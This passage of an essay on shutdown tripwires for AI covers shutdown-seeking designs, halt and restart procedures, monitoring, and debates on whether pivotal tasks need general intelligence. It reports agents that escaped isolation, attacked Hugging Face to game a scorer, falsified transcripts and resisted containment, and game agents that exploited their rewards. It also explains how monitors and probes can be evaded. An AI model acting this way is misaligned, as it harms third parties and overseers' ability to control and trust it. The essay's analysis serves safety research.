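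Developers could cause another failure by rewarding steps towards the button to speed up training. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analysed this kind of mistake. In their example, an agent has to pass through an intermediate state, at a small loss, to reach a valuable goal, and then has to wait a long time before it can try again. They describe the distorted reward as a mixture,

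(1 − β) × true reward + β × long-run value

where β measures how far the reward confuses a useful state with a valuable one. They proved that even a small fixed β can make the agent stay in the intermediate state for ever, if the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough. For example, suppose reaching the goal earns 1,000 points, the intermediate state mistakenly earns 50, and the wait lasts about 100 steps. Going to the goal repeatedly earns roughly 10 points a step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 50.

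An agent can reach the goal of shutdown only once per run, so this goal may be especially prone to this mistake. A designer that earned points for each correct puzzle answer, and could restart the puzzle, might keep answering the first nineteen problems and never submit the twentieth. Rewarding only the final press avoids this, but it would give the designer very little feedback to learn from.

One way to check whether an AI has this goal is to give it free access to the button and see whether it presses it. Slime Mold Time Mold's *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (2026), a half-joking blog post that reinvents the proposal, suggests this test. The result would be good evidence if the system expected the press to end its operation. But if a system with other goals expected the laboratory to restart it, it might press the button to pass the test. Goldstein and Robinson accept that their design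 doesn't solve the problem of an AI that behaves well only until its release, or of one whose goals later change.

A commenter on Zhang's post argued more generally that if developers could give an AI the goal of shutting down quickly, without side effects or successors, they could use the same skill to give it the goal of completing the pivotal task safely, making the shutdown goal unnecessary. Zhang replied that immediate shutdown might be an unusually easy case of a safe, limited goal. That is plausible because shutting down requires so little of the AI, but nobody has shown that training can separate this easy case from the hard ones.

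The same commenter argued that a clever AI might refuse to perform a task in exchange for being shut down. If it wants not to exist, and laboratories build only AIs that accept this exchange, it does better to be the kind of AI that refuses, because then it would not be built. Zhang proposed making the AI value the task for its own sake, but less than shutdown. The commenter pointed out that each such fix assumes more control over the AI's goals, and that developers had too little of that control to begin with.

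### Competition, dependence and welfare

A shutdown-seeking AI may be less useful than one without the goal, because it may stop before finishing its work or spend time trying to get itself shut down. Companies would then have a reason to leave the goal out, and a few that did so could create serious risks. Goldstein and Robinson suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs to test the development process and then releasing AIs with other goals. They admit that the released systems would no longer have the tripwire.

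Competition could also happen within one laboratory. If engineers trained many versions of the designer and kept those that delivered the most pumps, they would tend to discard the versions that shut down early. After several rounds, they might have removed the shutdown goal without deciding to. Building a system for a pivotal task reduces the pressure from customers, who might prefer another company's assistant, but it doesn't prevent this kind of selection.

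Goldstein and Robinson also note that the AI may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, since removing it would make shutdown less likely. A laboratory that wanted to correct a badly specified goal would therefore have to switch the AI off first, which should be easy because the AI's goal is to shut down.

Conitzer worries that people might come to depend on a shutdown-seeking AI for many years, perhaps for their survival, before it managed to shut itself down. They could go back to an earlier, less capable version, but if a widely publicised discovery had made the shutdown possible, that version might be able to use it too. Puzzles that an AI solves at once or not at all reduce this risk. The risk is also smaller for the molecular designer, which works for one laboratory on one project, although a halt halfway through the brain scanner project could still give a competitor time to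 catch up.

Finally, if the AI has experiences, making it want not to exist could make it suffer. Zhang lists this as a potential problem, and one commenter thought it should strongly bias researchers against the strategy. Zhang suspected that the AI seems to suffer mostly because people compare it to someone suicidal. An AI that loses points for running may experience nothing similar, but nobody can currently establish that.

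### What researchers have trained

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which developers trained an AI to seek its own shutdown and then tested whether this worked as a tripwire. Goldstein and Robinson report no data, Conitzer offers no experiment, and Martin and colleagues prove theorems about agents that no computer can run.

Some game-playing agents have ended or suspended their own play without being designed to. Slime Mold Time Mold cites several cases from a list kept by DeepMind's safety researchers. One agent killed itself at the end of the first level of *Road Runner* to avoid losing in the second. Another paused *Tetris* indefinitely to avoid losing, and a reimplementation of AlphaGo learned to pass forever. These agents were exploiting the rules of a game, but they fit the point about rewards because each stopped to avoid lowering its score or losing the game.

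Conitzer cites an opposite result from a study of agents rewarded for curiosity. They avoided dying even when death only sent them back to the start of the game, because the start had become too familiar to earn them much reward. Whether an agent seeks or avoids an ending can therefore depend on what it gets afterwards, in real learning systems as well as in AIXI. None of these agents had to choose between a useful task and a guarded button.

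The closest work on a language model is *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which gives a small model invented shutdown scenarios and has it choose between KEEP and STOP. The study tests whether changing the model's activations can move it towards STOP without affecting its answers on other subjects. This concerns accepting a shutdown rather than seeking one, and the paper cautions that a preference for KEEP doesn't demonstrate a motive for self-preservation. By the same reasoning, a preference for STOP wouldn't demonstrate a shutdown goal. To test for one, researchers would have to give a model a job and an obstacle, increase its abilities step by step, and see whether it used them to press the shutdown button before doing anything else.

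## Halting, investigating and restarting

When the molecular designer's tripwire goes off, the laboratory has to stop the computation and any copies and helper programs, leave physical work in a safe state, keep a record, and decide whether to restart. Theorists have written much less about these steps than about the tripwire itself. Most of the practical evidence comes from OpenAI, which went through these steps several times in 2026 with general AI agents rather than limited AIs.

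### The halt sequence

The simplest way to halt the designer is to send a stop signal to the machine running it. This fails if the signal gets lost, if the monitoring program has crashed, or if the designer is also running somewhere else. As Axios points out, strong AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one would not stop them. It is safer to require the designer to have permission to keep running. The monitor issues a permit every few seconds, and each processor stops when its permit expires.

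OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system for the company's research that ends a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains that every research job has its own identifier, and that the software running the model requests permission before it produces output. The delay occurs because the software stores permissions for a short time. If Control Room fails, frontier models produce no output until it is working again.

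The program that was using the model may keep running after the model is halted, although it gets no more output, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. For the molecular designer, that program might be a simulation the designer had started, or a helper with its own instructions. The laboratory should tie every helper to the permit of the program that started it, and search for programs running without a permit.

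Halting physical work needs different treatment. Suppose a robot is synthesising the designer's latest pump when the alarm goes off. Cutting the robot's power could leave a hot reaction with nothing to cool it. A separate controller should finish the cooling, add no more chemicals and lock the product away. Engineers have to write that routine in advance, because if the designer wrote it, the alarm would trigger instructions from the system under suspicion.

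The record should let engineers replay the moment of the alarm, so it has to include the designer's parameters and activations, the order it was working on, any random numbers it used and the monitor's scores. The designer must not be able to write to this record. Because the record contains a complete copy of a system that may be dangerous, the laboratory has to guard it as carefully as the original.

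### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

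Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had worked out the answers by other means but believed that an automated scorer would reject those answers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

These agents had broad knowledge of computers and people, and OpenAI had asked them to look for security flaws, so their behavior is poor evidence of what a system trained only on molecules would do. What OpenAI's staff did is more relevant, because people would have to make the same kinds of decision about a limited AI. OpenAI's technical report on the incident records four occasions when staff had a warning.

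| Date (2026) | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage remained unaware of the board |
| 27 June | An alert led to an evaluation whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
| 5 July | A service the agents had overloaded was down, and an intruder had administrator control of it | Staff rebuilt the service, blocked the known routes and resumed the tests on 7 July |
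| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity | Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |

Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuild, and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. No OpenAI alarm ended the attack. It wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

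Stopping the copies took longer than stopping the tests. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and by 23 July they believed they had shut down every workload using the main model's family. They then found another saved version still running and stopped it on 29 July, ten days after the alert. A laboratory with one chemistry system would have less to search, but if it uses a fresh copy for each order, it must keep an exact list of them from the start.

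The investigation also showed why a system should not have access to its own record. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with more than a thousand very long transcripts, so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The designer would leave a smaller record, but it would consist of activations and atomic coordinates, which people can't read directly.

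### What a 30-minute delay allows

A halt can be automatic, or it can wait for a person to confirm the alarm. The designer in the earlier example takes a million reasoning steps a day. The Hugging Face agents sent their 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly 280 in an average half-hour. The table uses both rates to estimate how much each system would do during delays of different lengths.

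| Time before the halt | Designer's reasoning steps | Agents' messages and files |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds (Control Room's limit) | 405 | 5 |
| 30 minutes | 20,800 | 280 |
| 1 hour | 41,700 | 560 |
| 5 hours 34 minutes (OpenAI on 19 July) | 232,000 | 3,100 |

More can happen in a bad half-hour than averages suggest. On 11 July, working Hugging Face credentials appeared on the agents' message board 29 minutes after an agent uploaded a file to Hugging Face. A reviewer who received an alert at the upload and used the full 30 minutes would have been one minute late. On 19 July, the agents did much of their damage to OpenAI's own systems after the alert. According to OpenAI's timeline, they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator control of a research cluster more than two hours after the alert, so a pause within 30 minutes would probably have prevented both.

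For the molecular designer, most of the 20,800 steps would be ordinary chemistry, and the laboratory can hold back the designs while somebody reviews the alarm. Waiting is risky because the designer might use the time to learn about the halt, and nobody knows how quickly it could do so.

Waiting for a review before halting also saves little time if false alarms are rare. With one false alarm a month and half an hour to review it, automatic pauses take up about 0.07% of the designer's running time. The designer can continue from its saved state if the alarm was false. At the much higher false alarm rates of current detectors, automatic pauses would keep the designer switched off most of the time, but reviewers couldn't keep up with the alarms either. So a laboratory with a tripwire accurate enough to use should pause the system first and then have a person decide whether to resume.

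People may have better reasons to wait before halting a system when the halt would interrupt something that can't easily resume, such as the robot's synthesis or a customer's work. Yet OpenAI chose automatic stops for customers who use its Astra models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the monitor may pause a task in ChatGPT or Codex until the user reviews it, while a task run through the company's API stops. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

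### OpenAI's alert procedure

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a procedure for its own research in which people decide whether to pause a model's activity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after this system flags concerning activity. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

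Even if everyone keeps to this schedule, up to an hour can pass before the pause. The procedure covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and any tool use by Astra. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

On 27 June, the on-call staff continued the evaluation because they saw no sufficient reason to stop it. Under the August rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false before continuing. This requirement suits a tripwire for strategic awareness, since the first alarm will probably be ambiguous.

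OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in a later replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they entered Hugging Face's systems.

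The claim is plausible, because OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning had not been running on these evaluations. However, OpenAI tested its system on an incident it already understood. For its investigation, the company had also used hindsight to make its monitor better at finding this kind of behaviour, which may have helped in the replay. METR did not check the claim. An earlier alert also would not have been enough by itself, since staff had received one two weeks before the breach and let the evaluation run.

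The monitor also has the usual weakness of relying partly on models' written reasoning. According to Fortune (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

The procedure was needed on 20 September, when a model that OpenAI was training reached the internet. According to Business Today, the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed.

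OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, whose monitor can order a stop without waiting for a person. That brings the company closer to its stated goal of autonomous shutdown for severe problems. CIOL points out that OpenAI has not published any independent test of the system, or any figures for how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms.

### Deciding whether to restart

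A laboratory should write its restart rules before the first alarm, because afterwards it will want to finish the pump and so have a reason to be lenient. A sensible rule would require an explanation that engineers can test. Suppose they think the alarm went off because the training data contained chemists' names. They should be able to remove the names, retrain the designer and repeat the order without setting off the alarm. They must leave the monitor unchanged during this test, or they won't know whether retraining the designer or changing the monitor prevented the alarm.

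OpenAI's restart on 7 July shows how an investigation can lead staff to fix the wrong thing. Staff closed the routes they had found, but the agents soon found another. The technical report says that the agents behind the new message board came from a model whose training had overlapped with the earlier message board and internet access. Its later analysis found that training had rewarded some of the behaviour that led to the incident. Repairing the service did not remove the model's tendency to look for ways around it. Deleting the chemists' names would be a similar mistake if the designer had learned about its customers from their orders.

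Somebody also has to approve the restart, preferably a person whose success doesn't depend on finishing the project. OpenAI says it is clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. According to The Decoder, METR has called on companies to log such incidents and investigate the causes of the most serious, including any "motives" that arose in training. METR says independent researchers should ideally conduct these investigations, or at least review them.

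### Raising the threshold and training away the alarm

Operators who want a result can also make the alarm less sensitive. Conitzer asks whether people whose AI had shut itself down would make shutdown harder and switch the AI back on. He thinks restarting might make sense if they had studied the event and learned something that made them comfortable doing so. Restarting immediately with a higher threshold for shutdown would make the safeguard pointless, and competing developers might keep raising the threshold until an unanticipated dangerous ability appeared.

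Each increase in the threshold can look reasonable. Suppose the designer's tripwire catches 90% of genuine cases at first, and each increase halves the false alarms but loses a tenth of the genuine cases still being caught. After five increases, false alarms have fallen by 97%, but the tripwire catches only 53% of genuine cases. The engineers see the drop in false alarms every day, but they don't see the missed cases, because those produce no alarm.

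Retraining the designer until the tripwire stops firing can be worse. In a hypothetical set of 100 versions of the designer, 20 have formed a model of their customers, and the tripwire detects 15 of those. If the laboratory discards the 15, 5 of the remaining 85 versions (5.9%) have a model that the tripwire misses.

If it instead retrains the 15 until they stop setting off the alarm, some will lose the model of customers and others will keep it in a form the alarm doesn't detect, because the training rewards any change that stops the alarm. If 10 lose it and 5 keep it, all 100 versions now pass the test, and 10% of them have a hidden model. Boxo and colleagues found dozens of directions for deception, which suggests that a network can represent a concept in many places where a probe would miss it.

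Retraining can still be useful. In a post on models that work for long periods, OpenAI reports that it turned observed failures into tests, and that improving a model's results on them led to safer behaviour in real use. One fault was that models forgot their instructions during long tasks, and the company addressed this cause by training them to remember better. A laboratory that retrains its designer should likewise correct the suspected cause, keep the tripwire's score out of the training, and check the new version with a second, previously unused detector. The second detector loses its value if the laboratory keeps retraining until it stops triggering too.

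The risk from repeated restarts adds up even if nobody changes the threshold. Suppose each new version of the designer has an 80% chance of setting off the alarm, an 18% chance of finishing the project safely, and a 2% chance of being dangerous without setting off the alarm. After every alarm, the laboratory builds another version, until one runs to the end or the laboratory reaches a limit it set beforehand.

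| Versions allowed | Finishes safely | Dangerous and undetected | Laboratory gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 2% | 80% |
| 3 | 44% | 5% | 51% |
| 5 | 61% | 7% | 33% |
| 10 | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| No limit | 90% | 10% | 0% |

Without a limit on restarts, the laboratory keeps going until a version doesn't set off the alarm, and one in ten such versions is dangerous. The project's risk is therefore 10%, five times the 2% risk for a single version. If the laboratory also raises the threshold after each halt, so that the chance of an undetected dangerous version grows from 2% to 4%, 6% and so on, the risk over five versions is 16% instead of 7%.

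The example assumes that the versions fail independently. If they all share one fault that the alarm can't detect, further restarts add less risk, but the absence of an alarm is also less reassuring. In either case, the laboratory should set the limit on restarts before it begins, while giving up still seems acceptable.

### Whether companies stop

No company has had to halt a limited AI in the middle of a pivotal task. The closest evidence is how AI companies have responded when a model crossed a threshold they had set, or when their controls failed.

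In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, before it had to act on that pledge. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its report "The end of voluntary pauses". Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

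The change reflects the worry about being overtaken by a less careful developer. But a laboratory attempting a pivotal task faces the same pressure after every alarm. If it will stop only when it has a comfortable lead, its tripwire gives little protection in a close race.

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached "Critical", a threshold for cyber abilities in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

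OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and held back its largest planned training run. It cited the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities as reasons and said the delays were costly. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company presented the measures as part of a broader tightening of standards as models grow more capable.

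Some critics thought OpenAI should have stopped earlier. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts thought the models behind the Hugging Face attack might already have crossed into a category for which the company's own policies required a temporary pause. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

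OpenAI resumed work quickly. On 18 August, Forkast quoted Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's alignment work, as saying, "We are very far from everything running back to normal." Ten days later, OpenAI restarted the large training run. On 1 September, it named Astra its first Critical model and announced that it would release the model soon, but would at first limit the most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers. The release began two days later.

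OpenAI argued that its safeguards had reduced the risk of severe harm enough to allow a release under the framework. In one test based on the hardest tasks from the Hugging Face evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had trained its newer models with that incident in mind, and as the company says, future incidents may not resemble it.

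The escape on 20 September led to another pause. The Insider reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI's post *Securing our frontier model training environment* (23 October) describes further containment, which the company tested by having its strongest models attack it. In late September, OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reports that it did so because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

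The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a company will act on a warning from its own tests before the model has caused public harm, although postponing a release is easier than abandoning a project. The August and September pauses were also real and expensive, but the company that wanted the models decided for itself when it was safe to continue.

An alarm about the molecular designer would look more like the one OpenAI received on 27 June, when no outside company had yet been breached and the staff on call let the evaluation continue. The laboratory might have only a high probe score to go on, while the pump worked perfectly well. Its staff would be much more likely to leave the system off if it had already been halted and they needed someone else's approval to restart it.

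## When a tripwire is needed and when it is not

The molecular designer's tripwire helps only if the designer could become dangerous and would do so slowly enough for a halt to work. Researchers disagree about both conditions. The table lists six scenarios for a laboratory that attempts a pivotal task.

| Scenario | What happens to the system | What a tripwire for strategic awareness does |
|---|---|---|
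| Narrow tool | It does the task and has no way of learning other subjects | Stays idle, as insurance |
| Gradual broadening | It reasons powerfully in one domain and slowly begins to reason about people | Halts it before it can resist |
| Sudden broadening | It goes from chemistry to strategic awareness between two checks | Goes off too late |
| Awareness required | It can't do the task without understanding people | Stops the work the laboratory wants |
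| Reliable alignment | It comes to understand people and still does what they intend | Serves as a backstop |
| General model, narrow use | It understood people before the project began | Goes off at once, unless it reacts only to the use of that understanding |

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures from amino acid sequences, is a narrow tool. Running it another million times would not give it a model of whoever supplied the sequence. If a pivotal task needed only tools like this, a laboratory could install technical tripwires at little expense and expect them never to go off. A semantic tripwire would be a nuisance because all its alarms would be false.

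The proposal is designed for gradual broadening. In the earlier timeline, the designer could reason about its customers by day 41, and that reasoning first changed a ranking on day 55. Even an alarm that took a week to detect the change would halt the designer a week before it acted on what it had learned. When broadening is sudden, those two weeks shrink to minutes or a few training steps.

Some tasks, such as alignment research or negotiating a treaty, require an AI to think about people constantly. A tripwire that reacted to such thinking would make the AI useless for these tasks, so the laboratory would have to choose another task or another safeguard. This kind of tripwire therefore suits only tasks that concern matter or mathematics, which is one reason nanotechnology comes up so often in the literature.

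If the system is reliably aligned, halting it wastes time and prevents no harm. The laboratory would still want the tripwire, because it can't be certain that the alignment is reliable. An engineer who is 95% sure accepts a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong about a system that far outperforms her.

Scientists already use general models for narrow work. Such a model needs its knowledge of people to read an order written in English, so a tripwire can't trigger on the knowledge itself. It can trigger if that knowledge affects, for example, how the model ranks two pumps. Detecting that effect is much harder than detecting that the AI has a model of the customer.

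### Whether a pivotal task needs general cognition

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo debated in writing which of these scenarios is realistic. Ngo was more optimistic. Yudkowsky asked readers not to call any of his replies his main argument, because he had chosen them to fit Ngo's questions.

Yudkowsky expected that after the first laboratory built an AGI that could become dangerously superhuman, it would have three months to two years before too many others had one. He gives his reasons in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a transcript from the same month, where he predicts that a second group would have the technology about a year after the first, followed by other companies, intelligence agencies and hobbyists. He thought that aligning a system strong enough to prevent this would take longer than the first laboratory had.

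The task must therefore be drastic. Yudkowsky's placeholder example is to build self-replicating nanomachines and use them only to melt every GPU, the type of chip most AI runs on. He said he didn't plan to do this and had a safer task in mind, which he didn't name. He uses the example to show how much power he thinks a pivotal task requires.

Work of that kind means searching through possible actions for those that lead to a chosen outcome, and Yudkowsky thought the danger came from the search itself. He compared a system that can engineer nanomachines but can't plot against people to one that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. Engineers might build such a driver on purpose, but a system simply trained to drive red cars would also learn to drive blue ones, because the two skills are nearly the same. He thought an AI that was good only at nanotechnology was possible in principle,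 "but not by default", and he didn't know how to build one.

He made an exception for mathematics. If a computer-checkable proof of some theorem would save the world, he would immediately make finding it the main line of research. A system might find the proof by combining a huge number of memorised shallow patterns with a deep search, without learning to think generally. He thought science was harder to confine because people have to judge the results, the system has to form hypotheses about the real world, and designing an experiment is itself planning. A system that only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would be significantly less dangerous, but he knew of no pivotal task that needed only that kind of analysis.

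Ngo replied that people's mix of abilities reflects their evolution, which selected them for surviving and gaining power over one another, and hardly at all for doing science. A neural network trained mainly to do science might therefore far exceed people at science while remaining poor at seeking power. He also doubted that a system would happen to develop a model of itself without strong pressure to do so.

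Yudkowsky accepted much of this but thought that Ngo overestimated how far a laboratory could develop scientific ability before the other abilities appeared. Evolutionary history supports both views. Humans took over the planet long before they had advanced mathematics, which suggests that selection affects the order in which abilities arrive. But the brains that later did the mathematics had been selected for chipping flint and outwitting rivals, so abilities can also appear without being selected for.

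Whether a tripwire is needed depends on how agentic the first system able to do a pivotal task would be, meaning how strongly it would pursue goals of its own over long periods. If the task is to design a pump, the laboratory needs to know whether a system weaker than a superintelligent agent could do it first. Describing what a superintelligent agent would do with the same order proves little, because such an agent would be dangerous whatever the order.

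Ngo suggested that it would help to measure how much extra reward the system gets from starting to model people, compared with getting better at nanotechnology. In the earlier example of the busy technician, that extra reward was small. Yudkowsky objected that humans developed nuclear power even though nuclear power stations never helped their ancestors to reproduce. Ngo's measure covers only direct pressure to model people, and misses any pressure towards general methods of learning that could later be applied to people.

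### Small amounts of dangerous thought

Ngo also asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system designing nanomachines is lethal if it spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators. It would be safe only if it spent so little time on this that it never completed the thought.

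That is a strong argument against relying on the ratio, but it is weaker when a monitor is running. One percent of the designer's million daily reasoning steps is 10,000. If a monitor had only a one in a thousand chance of catching each of those steps, and its misses were independent, it would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing them all in a day. A system that would be lethal without a tripwire could therefore be fairly easy to catch with one. The estimate fails if the system needs only a few steps to form its plan, or if the monitor misses all the steps for the same reason.

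Ngo also suggested training systems only on work that lasts hours or days. They might then lose track of what they were doing over a week, as the language models of the time did over a few pages. Yudkowsky said he would use a short attention window himself, among other tactics, but he warned that systems can work beyond such limits. The language model Transformer-XL had been trained with a window of, as he recalled, about 380 tokens and then worked with about 4,000. Anything the system stores could also carry information past the limit. Commercial developers want models that forget less, so a laboratory that wants a forgetful system for design work would probably have to train its own.

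### Gradual or sudden

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, took up the debate with Yudkowsky in November 2021. Shah agreed that high-impact plans require reasoning about consequences and that this reasoning is frightening. But he expected AI systems' rules of thumb to gradually become less shallow until they amounted to such reasoning. He thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change.

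Shah thought there would be a period in which a system planned around people but did so badly, and a tripwire could catch it then. He also argued that measures which don't solve alignment can still raise the level of intelligence at which a system becomes lethal. If several such measures, possibly including a tripwire, together raised that level above what a pivotal task needs, the laboratory could finish the task with a system that was capable enough to do it but not yet lethal.

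When Shah asked for a concrete story of how things would go wrong, Yudkowsky described a system trained on video games, puzzles, text and simple robot tasks. Its planning and its ability to unify what it knows each cross a threshold. It works out that some of its problems involve the people who generate text, and it visibly begins to manipulate them. The company notices, but its researchers can only remove the symptom because they have no remedy for the underlying problem. Meanwhile, AGI is becoming easier for everyone else to build.

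In this story the laboratory sees the danger in time and stops, but is then overtaken. Yudkowsky made the same objection when Shah proposed using narrow AI to explain what the parts of a neural network do. He said better transparency would give developers stronger evidence that a system was planning to kill them without giving them a way to change it. A tripwire is therefore only as useful as what the laboratory can do with the time it gains. The laboratory might be able to do a lot if a stray comment field in the training data caused the problem, but very little if the training method did.

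*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* makes the most explicit argument for sudden broadening, claiming that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. The essay compares this to Turing-completeness: a set of rules for manipulating data can either carry out every possible computation or it can't, and a set that falls just short is far weaker. On this view, a system would need general intelligence to do research that matters, and any system with general intelligence could plot as well as it could design.

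Even on this view there may be a gap, because a newly general system could take time to grow into its abilities. Humans had brains of modern size for thousands of years before they built civilisations. The essay considers a method much like a tripwire, in which developers would run detectors throughout training, stop as soon as general intelligence begins to form, and study the resulting weak system. One difficulty it lists is that nobody has such detectors. Another is that the weak system's behaviour would still come mostly from its older, specialised parts, so studying it might reveal little about what came next. The system might also already be almost able to escape. And developers now use so much computing power that the first general system could pass through the weak stage within a few steps of one training run.

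Whether a change is too sudden to catch depends partly on how often the laboratory checks for it. Suppose the change from harmless to dangerous takes 200 training steps, and each check uses as much computing power as 20 steps. Checking every 1,000 steps adds 2% to the computing power used, but gives only a 20% chance that a check falls during the change. Checking every 200 steps guarantees a check during the change and adds 10%. If the change takes only 10 steps, the laboratory has to check every 10 steps for the same guarantee, which triples the total computing power used. A check during the change helps only if the detector can detect a partly formed ability.

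The available measurements suggest gradual change. In the OpenAI training run described earlier, for instance, signs of evaluation awareness became more common but still appeared in only a minority of cases. But that model had already learned about tests, developers and AI from its training text, and was only becoming readier to use those concepts. The molecular designer would be acquiring them for the first time, and nobody has measured how quickly that happens.

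### Dividing the work into bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that AI could reach superintelligent levels as a collection of services, each with a limited purpose, limited resources and a limited range of permitted effects. He rejects the assumption that one mind would do the whole task. Drexler popularised the idea of molecular nanotechnology, so his account of how AI might do engineering design bears directly on the example of the pump.

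In Drexler's design service, a conversational interface turns what a customer wants into a rough concept, and another component turns the concept into a technical specification. The core then repeatedly generates, simulates and scores candidate designs, and stores good results in a library for later use. None of these components has the job of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world. Drexler expects optimisation to reinforce these limits, because a component that does work outside its task will be less efficient, and developers will select against it.

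Yudkowsky expects strong optimisation to find general abilities because one general pattern solves many subproblems at once, whereas Drexler expects it to remove whatever the task doesn't use. Both could be right about different systems. Generality is of little use to a component that solves one kind of problem with limited computing power, but it is very useful to a single system that must handle every stage of a project.

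Drexler also offers a way to keep an adviser from manipulating its customers. Suppose the designer can recommend a pump worth 100 points that customers accept half the time, or one worth 80 that they accept 90% of the time. If its score depends on whether the customer accepts, the average scores are 50 and 72, and the designer gains by learning what customers will accept. If developers score each recommendation as if the customer had accepted it, the scores are 100 and 80, so the designer recommends the better pump and gains nothing from influencing anyone. This would remove one incentive for the designer to model its customers, as long as training gave it exactly that objective.

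Unlike the designers of the behaviorist genie, Drexler doesn't think that limiting a system's task requires limiting its knowledge. A translation service can benefit from knowing a great deal about the world and still only translate. A tripwire for knowledge of people would be wrong for much of his system, since the interface has to understand customers. But if the laboratory separated the interface from the core, which receives a specification and needs to know only chemistry, it could still use a strict tripwire in the core.

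Some of Drexler's own cautions make this less reassuring. He says that AI services could make dangerous agents easier to build and that researchers need to study when agent-like behaviour emerges from a system of services. Carlsmith's automated chief executive, made of several narrow programs, is an example of such behaviour. Yudkowsky's reply to Ngo about systems that only write plans also applies. He argued that a plan powerful enough to change the world is dangerous even if people carry it out, because they may not understand where it leads. Tests and simulations can partly address that worry for a pump, but much less so for a plan to reorganise a country.

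### What developers have built since 2021

Narrow AI systems have continued to be useful in science. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, introduced in 2025, takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how changes to them would affect gene activity. Like AlphaFold, it predicts and doesn't plan, and nobody has reported signs of strategic awareness in either. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that if designing nanofactories were the same sort of problem as protein folding, people could safely do it with a successor to AlphaFold, but he didn't believe it was. These systems show that AI can make predictions at a superhuman level while staying narrow, but it remains an open question whether the same is possible for design.

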